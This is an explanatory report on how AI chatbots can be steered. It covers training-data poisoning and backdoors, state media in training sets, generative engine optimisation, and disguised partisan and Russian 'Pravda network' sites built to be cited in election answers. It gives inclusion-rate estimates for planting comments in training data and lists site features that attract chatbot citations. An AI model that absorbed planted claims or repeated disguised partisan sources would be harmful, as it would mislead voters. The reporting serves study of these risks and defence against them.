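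The figure of 250 does not apply to political beliefs. A made-up trigger appears almost nowhere else, so the model doesn't learn from ordinary text what should follow it. A well-known politician appears in a huge number of other documents, many of which contradict the planted claim, and a larger dataset contains more of them. Souly and colleagues also measured their pretraining backdoors without realistic post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German one.

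Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. It adds that attackers' main difficulty is getting their text into the dataset. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer.

### From the comment box to the dataset

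Anyone can try to get text into a dataset by posting comments on other people's websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often this would work. To avoid harming real sites, they took saved web pages, replaced existing comments with their own, and ran the pages through the public software behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. They then multiplied three probabilities:

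$$P(\text{included}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{comment extracted}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes filters}} \approx 0.0013$$

Comments appeared on 3.4% of 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text in open training datasets. Extraction software, which strips out menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The dataset's filters then kept 5.5% of pages: 28.8% passed rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed language checks, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality classifier. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of attempts would end up in the training data.

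To get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about $250 / 0.0013 \approx 190{,}000$ pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. That count includes pages with no comment section, and an attacker who skipped those would need to post only about 6,300 comments. But many comment sections require an account, and in the researchers' breakdown by platform, only about 23% of pages with comments had forms open to anyone. If an attacker could use only those, the chance of inclusion would fall from 0.13% to about 0.03%, and the number of pages to try would rise to roughly 820,000. Spam protection that doesn't show up in a saved page would raise it further.

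More seriously, the calculation combines two different attacks. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens and were largely gibberish, while Graf and colleagues' comments were fluent questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. Nobody has shown that 250 short, readable comments can plant anything in a model.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before they train on it, which removes nearly all the backdoor material but leaves most of the partisan claims. When Graf and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, the planted claim survived in 65.3% of the documents that favoured one brand over another, while the backdoor gibberish survived in only 1.2%. Partisan claims probably survive more often because they look like ordinary writing.

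Advertisements failed as a route into training data, even though anyone can pay to put words on thousands of sites without the owners' approval. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on archived pages. Almost all the slots were empty, because the advertisement loads only when a visitor's browser runs the page's code. When the researchers opened 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but with separate frames that text extraction can't read. The little text they could extract didn't come from advertisers.

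### How far did the planted preference move the models?

Graf and colleagues then tested how comments affect a model once they are in its training data. They chose three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and, for each pair, wrote 60 short exchanges that favoured one side. They put 40 of these into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights and kept 20 for testing. The score is how often the model gives a higher probability to the answer that favours the planted brand than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no bias towards either brand would score about 50%.

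The table shows how many percentage points the score rose, compared with a clean model of the same size, when poison made up 0.1% of the tokens.

| Model size (weights) | Rise before post-training | Rise after post-training | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
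| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Before post-training, the poison had about the same effect on models of every size. After post-training, the larger models retained much less of that effect. The remaining effect in the largest model may be little more than noise, since a hundredth as much poison left almost the same rise, 2.3 points. The most natural-looking comments, which had no question and answer labels, had no measurable effect on the largest model after post-training.

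Results at the lower doses suggest that Souly and colleagues' main idea extends to belief shifts, even though their number doesn't. At a rate of 0.01%, the smallest model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points before post-training. At 0.001%, the 709-million-weight model trained on about 280,000 and shifted by 11.1 points. The amount of poison and the size of the effect were similar, although the poison's share of the data differed tenfold. Unlike the backdoor, the belief shift grew gradually with the dose and levelled off at around 20 points.

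These doses are large for a commenter. Even the lowest dose for the largest model, about 520,000 tokens, equals some 10,000 comments of that length. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, getting that many included would take around eight million attempts. The result would be a rise of about two points in a model far smaller than any major assistant.

We can't yet conclude that big commercial models are safe. Graf and colleagues used one post-training recipe on small models, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported lasting belief shifts in models of up to 7 billion weights. The two teams used different post-training data, which may explain why their results differ. Neither tested political candidates. A model's view of a famous candidate would probably be harder to shift than its view of a car brand, and its view of an obscure candidate easier, because there is less other text about obscure candidates.

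### State media in the training data

Governments already publish far more text than a commenter could. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues used six studies to test whether this text affects what models say. They believe the influence so far has been unintentional, so it isn't data poisoning in the strict sense. A deliberate campaign could use the same mechanism, and the Pravda network of pro-Russian websites may be such a campaign.

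Researchers in the first study collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had either scripted for newspapers or distributed through Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched CulturaX, an open multilingual training dataset, for documents that shared long sequences of words with these articles. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches were on known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still take in most of this text.

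Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the second study looked for traces of it in their models. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of a 20-word phrase typical of state media and checked whether it completed the phrase correctly. The models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. Their training data very probably included state media, but this doesn't show that it changed the opinions they express.

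In the third study, which tested causation, researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen relatively little Chinese, and then gave it ordinary English post-training. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web text. When asked in Chinese about China's government, the model trained on only 6,400 scripted articles answered more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. All three kinds of text raised the figure, but the scripted articles raised it most. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles said that China is a democratic country.

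Because the researchers chose the training text for each version, they can attribute the difference to that text. But 6,400 articles would probably not be enough to shift a commercial assistant. The researchers trained Llama on them in a concentrated block after its main pretraining, and little of its other training text was in Chinese. In an ordinary web crawl, the same articles would be scattered among a vast number of other pages.

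In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants read the two answers side by side in one language, without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they picked each answer about equally often. An AI judge found the same pattern in other commercial models, and it was stronger in larger ones, rising from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for GPT-4o. The fifth study repeated the comparison using questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, with the same result.

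The researchers varied only the language of the question, so these comparisons show that language changes the answer, but the reason could be something other than state media. People who write in Chinese may describe China more favourably, even if they have never copied an official article. Censorship may also have removed critical text, which is also state control, but different from publishing propaganda.

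The sixth study is correlational. It covered 37 countries, each home to most of the world's speakers of its main language, and compared models' answers in that language with their answers in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models favoured its government in the local language. But countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, and a comparison between countries can't separate the effects of all these differences.

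Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains all the results. Their argument is convincing about the direction of the effect. The size of the effect in commercial models is unknown, because nobody outside the companies can remove state media from the training data and retrain the model.

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author of the paper, has since rerun the main tests on current models. Every model still gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, so two years of better post-training have evidently not removed the pattern. Across 38 countries, local-language answers leaned more pro-government where the press was less free (a correlation of −0.89). The newer models also completed far more of the state media phrases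 from memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China of nine models in both languages, which may reflect its developer's choices as well as its training data.

### Which languages are most exposed?

A dataset published in October 2026 shows how unevenly state media is spread across languages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open training datasets. They also recorded whether each outlet is editorially independent, like the BBC, or state-controlled, like Russia's RT.

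Controlled outlets supplied 39% of English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The steep rise after 2024 came mainly from independent broadcasters blocking the software that collects web pages, while controlled outlets mostly stayed open. When publishers keep their work from AI companies, governments that want their own work read supply a larger share of the training data. These percentages use each outlet's 2025 classification for every year, and the American government's foreign broadcasters had just moved into the controlled group. With the 2022 classification, the share still rises from 33% to 82%. All state media together make up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages.

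State media is a major source for some smaller languages. It supplies 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and in both languages almost 60% of those state media pages come from government-controlled outlets. A high share doesn't always mean government control, since state media also supplies 7.7% of the Norwegian Nynorsk pages, all from independent outlets.

The share for Chinese is only 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The figures differ partly because Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues also counted copies elsewhere. If only 12% of the matching documents Waight and colleagues found were on known government or news sites, those would make up about 0.2% of the Chinese text. Li and colleagues' figures for other languages may also be too low wherever other sites copy official articles.

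The same articles can also affect a model after training, when an agent retrieves them. Li and colleagues asked four older models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and gave them articles from the claimants' state media. The articles moved the answers towards the claims of the country that published them, and the English-language articles, which governments write for foreign readers, had the strongest effect.

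### What is in the commercial datasets?

All the direct counts above come from open datasets. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may collect different pages, remove more of them, pay for better sources or rewrite what they keep. Graf and colleagues' 5.5% applies to one public set of filters, and a company with stricter filters could have a much lower figure. The memorisation tests show that commercial models were trained on some state media, but they don't show how much, or how much weight the developer gave it.

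Evidence from open datasets suggests that different collections of training data can have similar politics. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training data of three open models, chosen because their datasets didn't overlap. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios from 1.66 to about 6.3 to one. Positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, were very similar across the pretraining datasets. The positions in the data also correlated at 0.88 with those the models expressed, though this alone doesn't prove that the data caused the models' positions.

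If commercial datasets resemble one another as closely, text that spreads widely across the web would tend to shift several products in the same direction. In the model of joint failure, $r$ would be high for this route. A developer could measure the effect by training two otherwise identical models, one without the suspect text, and asking both the same political questions. None of the large companies appears to have published such a comparison for its assistant.

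## Can a website built for chatbots shape their election answers?

Data poisoning is slow, but a new web page can reach an agent's users within hours. Caucus AI, a company that tracks chatbots' answers about candidates, found that newly published Wikipedia content appeared in a chatbot's answer after about 12 minutes, according to *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Straits Times. Answers can be corrected almost as quickly, because removing a page from the results requires no retraining.

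### From question to citation

Suppose a voter in western Michigan asks a chatbot which House candidates care about affordability. The chatbot doesn't always search the web before answering. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for ISD by de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), found that when chatbots answered ordinary voting questions without citing anything, probably because they hadn't searched, only a third of the answers were complete.

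If the product searches the web, the model rewrites the question as several short queries, perhaps "Michigan 4th district candidates 2026" and "McCann cost of living plan". The voter may never see these queries. A search index, a stored and ranked copy of much of the web, returns a list of matching pages with titles and short extracts. Programs called crawlers fill the index by visiting sites and copying their pages, so a site that blocks crawlers may be missing from the list. The agent reads a handful of the listed pages, or passages from them, then writes the answer and attaches links to some of its sentences. A linked page doesn't necessarily support the sentence that cites it.

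A long-established site has an advantage when the index ranks pages, because reputation and links from other sites usually count there. After that, how well a page fits the query matters more. A single page that lists every candidate in a district, with a line on each issue, answers the voter's question almost completely, while a newspaper may have spread the same facts over forty articles. Clear headings and short answers also help, since a passage cut from such a page still makes sense alone. A recent date helps when the question is about the next election. In a small race, there may be hardly any competing pages. The model can judge a page's relevance from its text, but the page's reliability depends largely on things outside the text, such as who runs the site and whether they correct mistakes.

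Some established publishers also block AI crawlers, which can keep their articles out of chatbots' answers. In its press release *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk*, the public-affairs firm Dewey Square Group reports checking which of 153 American news and political outlets admit 27 AI crawlers. Far-right sites and those with very low factual ratings were more open than centre-left or highly factual ones. This is only indirect evidence about what chatbots retrieve, because the study covered crawlers that collect training data, and a publisher can block those while admitting the ones that serve search. Dewey Square also audits websites for clients, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

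### Generative engine optimisation

The term comes from *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*, a 2023 paper by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues. They used "generative engine" for a system that searches the web and writes one answer from what it finds, and asked how a publisher who can't see inside the system could still win a larger share of the answer. One of their measures of that share was

$$\text{visibility of page } i = \frac{\sum_{s \in S_i} |s|\, e^{-\text{pos}(s)/|S|}}{\sum_{s \in S} |s|}$$

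Here $S$ is the set of sentences in the answer, $S_i$ is the set of those that cite page $i$, $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$, and $\text{pos}(s)$ is its position in the answer. A page scores well if the sentences that cite it contain many words and appear near the top.

In their main experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote answers from the top five Google results for each query, and the researchers tested nine ways to rewrite a page. Adding quotations, statistics or references to sources worked best, raising visibility by up to about 40%, though none of these changes has to make a page more accurate. Repeating search keywords, an old trick for ranking higher on Google, did little or nothing. Adding references helped low-ranked pages most. It more than doubled the visibility of pages that ranked fifth, while pages that ranked first lost about 30%.

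The model is very old, and the experiment began with pages already in the top five, when getting there is often the harder part. Evidence from the 2026 campaign is more recent but much less rigorous. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study of Georgia's Senate race in which chatbots kept citing the issue pages of the Democratic senator, Jon Ossoff, which the researchers called "detailed" and "clearly labeled". That fits the older result, but Ossoff was also the incumbent, and a comparison of two candidates can't separate the effect of a website's layout from other differences between them. The same study found that Republicans did better on economic messages. Caucus AI noticed that three chatbots repeated "Fish. Family. Freedom.", the slogan of Alaska Senate candidate Mary Peltola, and its co-founder Meg Schwenzfeier told The New York Times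 that they were still exploring why.

### The Ballot Brief

Ben Torres Ezrick, who had held senior roles at Google, Zoom and the video platform Rumble, used teams of AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of candidates from across the web. He published them on the Ballot Brief, a site meant for chatbots as well as people. Duncan and Schaul (2026), in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, tested how much chatbots used it. Working for The Washington Post with the data firm Promptwatch, they sent the same request to chatbots from six companies for an address in each of the country's 3,100 counties, asking for a guide to every November race with the candidates' positions on the biggest issues.

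ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers, more than any other source, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Ezrick's own data showed that Microsoft's AI systems referenced the site more than 680,000 times in 30 days. Chatbots also regularly cited two similar sites, DecodeTheVote and Smarter.Vote, which are also tiny operations that depend on AI. Smarter.Vote's founder, Jacob Loukota, thinks chatbots favour his site because it cites its sources. He hadn't planned to attract chatbots this way, but citing sources is one of the methods that worked for Aggarwal and colleagues.

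The site contained many mistakes. It credited Senator Jon Husted of Ohio with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the error to the Post. It also merged two Californian candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile and gave several House members the wrong committee jobs. Ezrick made several changes after the Post showed him its findings.

*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), a companion article by the same reporters, measured errors in more than 3,000 of the guides. The chatbots left out the congressional district in 48% of them and named the wrong one in about 11%, or 22% of the guides that named a district. In one case, ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district because a small site, myvotega.com, had done so. The site's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that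 ChatGPT had cited him, and he fixed the error. The reporters didn't trace every mistake to a website, and some look like the chatbots' own. For example, ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that doesn't exist.

After the Post shared its results with OpenAI, a second round of tests found the Ballot Brief in only 4% of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI said it acts on problems that people report, which probably explains much of the fall. But in the same week, Ballotpedia, an established election encyclopedia with a staff of about 90, stopped blocking ChatGPT. Faulty security settings had caused the block by accident, and two former analytics chiefs from Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign had discovered it in their own tests. The return of this better-known rival may partly explain why ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief less.

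Claude, by contrast, mostly used established nonprofit voter guides in the first round and frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in the second. Anthropic did not explain the change. One man's website was therefore a source for products from three competing companies, each with its own models. This sort of shared dependence makes $r$ high in the model of joint failure, and a voter who checked ChatGPT's answer against Copilot's could have found the same mistake in both.

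Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, sees the case as political capture, but the Post's reporting supports a narrower worry. Ezrick used to work at Rumble, which provides technology for Donald Trump's Truth Social. However, the mistakes the Post lists don't consistently favour either party, and nothing in its articles suggests that Ezrick meant to mislead anyone. Someone who did want to mislead voters could have built the same site with the same tools, and would have chosen plausible errors that were harder to find.

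### Partisan sites dressed as local news

"Pink slime" is journalists' slang for partisan websites that pose as independent local news outlets. In September 2026, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, published an audit in Politico magazine of how often chatbots cite such sites. They wrote questions based on recent coverage of candidates and issues from 12 of the sites and put them to seven chatbots. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the audit's finding that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited a pink slime site and only one mentioned that the source was partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, pink slime sites were the only sites cited in the text, although others appeared in the list at the end.

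ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. These percentages imply 24 answers per chatbot, with 17 citing the sites for ChatGPT and 7 for Grok. A ranking based on so few answers could easily change in a second test. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, even though NewsGuard had chosen six of each. NewsGuard suggests that the gap may be due less to bias in the models than to the progressive sites publishing more often. If so, a political group could gain citations by publishing more.

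NewsGuard asked about things that the partisan sites had covered, so the 48.2% doesn't apply to election questions in general. It is closer to a measure of what happens when a partisan site has a story that fits the question. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) also points out that NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

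Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) summarises a more secretive case that NPR found in October, involving a network of 37 websites that mostly promoted Democrats. Someone had set up all of them on 15 September, and registered all but one within eight minutes. Ten posed as local news outlets, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive House race. All 16 stories published by the Kalamazoo Beacon, for instance, were about Sean McCann, the Democrat in Michigan's 4th district. The sites allowed a long list of AI crawlers, presented many articles as questions and answers, and listed their contents in a plain-text file called llms.txt, which few websites have. NPR couldn't find out who ran them. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee and one of the promoted candidates denied involvement.

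NPR asked ChatGPT 37 questions, once each, and 19 of the answers cited the network. When NPR asked which House candidates in McCann's district care about affordability, ChatGPT put McCann first for having the "most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to the Beacon. In answers about five Michigan city council candidates, it cited one of the network's sites every time. Questions about such races are close to what researchers call data voids, where little reliable material exists, so a new site has almost no competition.

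Gemini cited none of the sites, though it declined to answer seven of the questions. Google Search didn't show the sites on its first page either, but at least one had ranked there earlier in October, above Ballotpedia. Google said it had detected a policy violation and acted swiftly, and that its AI features rely on its search rankings. Gemini may therefore have cited none of the sites because Google had already removed them from its index, not because the model identified them as fakes.

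### Why did ISD find so little partisan material?

The ISD study at first seems to contradict all this. De la Fuente and colleagues tested six models in June 2026 and found that 60% of the citations in answers to ordinary voting questions went to government sites and another 25% to civic nonprofits. No model tended to cite partisan sources.

| Test (2026) | What the questions were about | Answers | Result |
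|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June | Voting rules in ten states | 1,800 | 60% of citations went to government sites |
| NewsGuard, September | Stories that 12 partisan sites had covered | 168 | 48.2% of answers cited such a site |
| Duncan and Schaul, September and October | A full voter guide for one address | Over 3,000 | ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers, later 4% |
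| NPR, October | Candidates, mostly in close House races | 37 from ChatGPT | 19 cited the hidden network |

The difference most likely comes from the questions. ISD asked how to vote, which every state explains on an official website. The others asked about candidates, and no government office publishes a neutral comparison of their views on housing. ISD also tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may search differently from the apps voters use. Even on voting procedures, though, the States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

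Good sources didn't guarantee good answers in the ISD study. GPT-5.5 cited government sites 95% of the time and Gemini only 38%, yet they were the two most accurate models. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time in English, and Gemini 84%. Across all the models, the figure was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish. Five of the six gave an outdated deadline for Arizona voters to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot. ISD suspects that current information was hard to find. Nobody had planted anything, but the models still made the same mistake because they relied on the same poor material.

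De la Fuente and colleagues claim more than their data support when they write that the citation mix "shows no evidence of successful training data manipulation". Citations show only which sources a model retrieved and credited. A claim planted in its training data could affect an answer even if every link in that answer leads to a government site.

### Campaigns now write for chatbots

Campaigns of both parties have noticed how much the available pages matter to chatbots' answers. In June, Run for Something, a progressive group that recruits young candidates, launched CampSight, a tool that checks what chatbots say about a candidate and suggests changes to the candidate's online presence. Dustin Lloyd used it in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature. A chatbot asked whom to support had recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, because of her focus on small businesses. Lloyd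 shared that focus, but his website hardly showed it. After he published a question-and-answer page about himself, the chatbot favoured him.

Republicans are interested too. A spokesperson for the party's Senate campaign committee told NOTUS that any campaign that ignored language models risked falling behind. *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes a more ambitious plan that Visigent, a Texas firm, wrote as a pitch for Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger for governor of Massachusetts. Visigent proposed hundreds of policy pages designed for AI, paid placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and posts on Reddit and YouTube. The firm would track the chatbots' answers and keep changing the material until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. Minogue's campaign didn't respond to Reuters,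 so it is unclear whether it bought any of these services.

Reuters reports fees that range from hundreds of dollars a month for monitoring to tens of thousands when they include consulting and buying media. These fees roughly indicate the fixed cost $F$ in the cost formula, at least for legal methods, and they are small compared with the budget of a statewide campaign. It is less clear how much influence they buy. Jordan Haines, who leads the team behind CampSight, told Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control". Beth Simone Noveck, who studies AI and democracy at Northeastern University, told The New York Times that the models change so unpredictably that the process is very hard to control. Haines has a tool to promote, but both could be right, because a little-known candidate can fill a gap with one good page, while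 a candidate for governor has to compete with thousands of pages that other people wrote.

### Does a citation change the answer?

Most of these tests counted links, but a link doesn't prove that the linked page affected the answer, since other pages might have supplied the same fact. Citation counts could also understate a site's influence, because a model can take a claim from one page and cite another.

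After OpenAI responded to NPR's findings, NPR ran one query five more times. ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon every time, but only some of the answers described McCann as having the most detailed affordability plan. Lloyd's case is better evidence of an effect, because the recommendation changed after he edited his site. Even so, the edit may not have caused the change, since chatbots often give different answers to the same question and the product may have changed in the meantime. A proper test would save one set of search results, ask the model the same question many times with and without the page, and compare the recommendations. Aggarwal and colleagues came fairly close to this, but they measured how much of an answer was credited to a page, not which side the answer favoured.

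These tests show that a new website can get into a large share of chatbot answers within weeks, and that the answers sometimes repeat its mistakes. They did not record whether anyone believed an answer or changed their vote because of it.

### Informing, optimising and deceiving

A publisher might inform, optimise or deceive. Informing means putting accurate material where people and software can find it. Optimising means choosing the form, place and quantity of that material for its effect on models. Deceiving means stating something false or hiding who is speaking.

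Lloyd's edits mostly supplied information, and they are hard to object to. The chatbot had left out something true about him, and voters were better off once it was included. De la Fuente and colleagues themselves urge election officials to update their websites and keep them readable by crawlers. If campaigns didn't do the same, chatbots would still describe their candidates, using whatever else was online.

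Visigent's plan is harder to judge. Its defenders can say that campaigns have always written for whoever passes their message on, including newspaper editors and Google, and that rival campaigns are free to do the same. Critics can say that the pages exist to produce a particular answer, and that the firm would revise them until chatbots gave it. An undecided voter who asks a chatbot for a comparison expects it to weigh the candidates' positions, but may instead get an answer shaped by one campaign's testing. Money also matters more than in Lloyd's case, because one page costs almost nothing, while hundreds of pages and paid placements cost much more. Much depends on whether the paid articles are labelled as advertisements, since without a label they pass for independent support.

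Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns and their allies to optimise for chatbots, but that posing as a news outlet is deception. By that standard, the Kalamazoo Beacon was deceptive even if every sentence in it was true, because readers give a newspaper's judgment of a candidate more weight than the candidate's own. In the network's defence, most of its sites were openly partisan and linked to sources such as voting records, and Patrick Warren of Clemson University told NPR that disguised advertising has a long history. But a reader who visits a disguised site can at least notice that all 16 stories praise the same man, while a chatbot's user sees one sentence and a link with a respectable name.

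Disclosure on the page doesn't fully solve this, because people who read only a chatbot's summary will see the notice only if the chatbot includes it. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that one site promoting Israel's views to AI models names its registered foreign agent at the foot of every page. In NewsGuard's audit, just one answer in 168 told the user that a source was partisan.

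## Do foreign propaganda campaigns succeed in steering chatbots?

Researchers disagree about how much the Pravda network, which spreads Russian propaganda, affects chatbots' answers. By early 2025, it was publishing millions of articles a year on about 150 websites, compared with 37 websites in the hidden network behind the Kalamazoo Beacon.

### The Pravda network

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, found that an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea runs the network, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The sites publish nothing original. Software copies material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, translates it, and posts it on sites aimed at particular countries, languages or subjects, such as NATO. By 2026 the network had grown to nearly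 300 sites, according to Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot and the fake Meloni quotes*.

The usual estimate of the pro-Russia network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, an American nonprofit that studies disinformation. The project counted 97 distinct sites under 182 web addresses. It recorded what ten of them published in 48 hours, an average of 213 articles each, and scaled this up. The estimate is rough, since one Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles in the sample. It is also probably too low, because the sample left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together.

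Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and half of the network's Telegram channels had eight followers or fewer.

### Who is the network for?

The sites have no search function, their pages often fail to scroll, and their machine translation turns the BRICS group of countries into "BRIKS". Russia has paid for much better outlets when it wanted human readers. The American Sunlight Project therefore concluded that the most likely audience was crawlers, the software that collects pages for search engines and training datasets. It used the term "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model) for publishing propaganda in bulk so that AI systems become more likely to repeat it. The term covers both poisoning training data and slanting search results.

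The project gave two other possible motives, both compatible with grooming. The network might be trying to saturate the web so that its articles reach people and reference works. It might also be exploiting people's tendency to believe claims they have seen several times, especially from sources that look independent.

The evidence of intent is all indirect. Viginum found that the sites use search engine optimisation, but so do most publishers. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI". This shows that one propagandist had the goal, but NewsGuard doesn't report that he runs the network. The American Sunlight Project says the network appeared in February 2023, soon after ChatGPT, but NewsGuard dates its launch to April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. A contractor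 paid by volume might build a similar network without trying to influence chatbots, and Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Almost four in five of the links were on the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and 133 were on the English one.

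Articles from the Pravda network have also reached the Common Crawl web archive. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found about 40,000 of the network's English pages there by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Each monthly release of the archive holds roughly two billion pages, and a page in the archive may never reach a model. When DFRLab gave an open model from Meta the first sentence of an RT article about supposed American bioweapons laboratories, the model completed it almost word for word. The model reproduced nothing from another Russian propaganda site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab couldn't properly test Pravda articles because most are newer than the model. State media in general has left traces in commercial models, but nobody has shown that the Pravda network has.

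### Two audits with very different results

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three prompts for each claim. In the "innocent" prompt, it asked neutrally whether the claim was true. In the "leading" prompt, it assumed the claim was true and asked for details. In the "malign" prompt, it tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes including instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48% and gave no useful response in 18%.

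Alyukov and colleagues ran their own audit on 22 April 2025, about seven weeks after NewsGuard published. They asked each chatbot 13 questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and found that only 5% of answers supported a false claim.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 15 that the network had spread | 5 from NewsGuard, 5 other narrow ones, 3 widely debunked ones |
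| Wording | Innocent, leading and malign prompts | Yes-or-no questions |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok) |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a warning to be cautious | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 33% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

The wording of the prompts probably explains most of the gap. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim as fact. (Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, was never available in Ukraine.) Alyukov and colleagues asked *whether* Zelensky had banned it, which doesn't presuppose that he had, and none of the 32 answers cited a Pravda site.

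The malign prompts test whether a propagandist can use a chatbot as a writing tool. This matters, but it is weak evidence of what a curious voter would read. In a hypothetical case where chatbots failed on 5% of innocent prompts, 30% of leading ones and 65% of malign ones, the average would be 33%, although a voter who asked neutrally would rarely be misled. NewsGuard reported only the combined figure, and Alyukov and colleagues criticise it for not publishing its full set of prompts.

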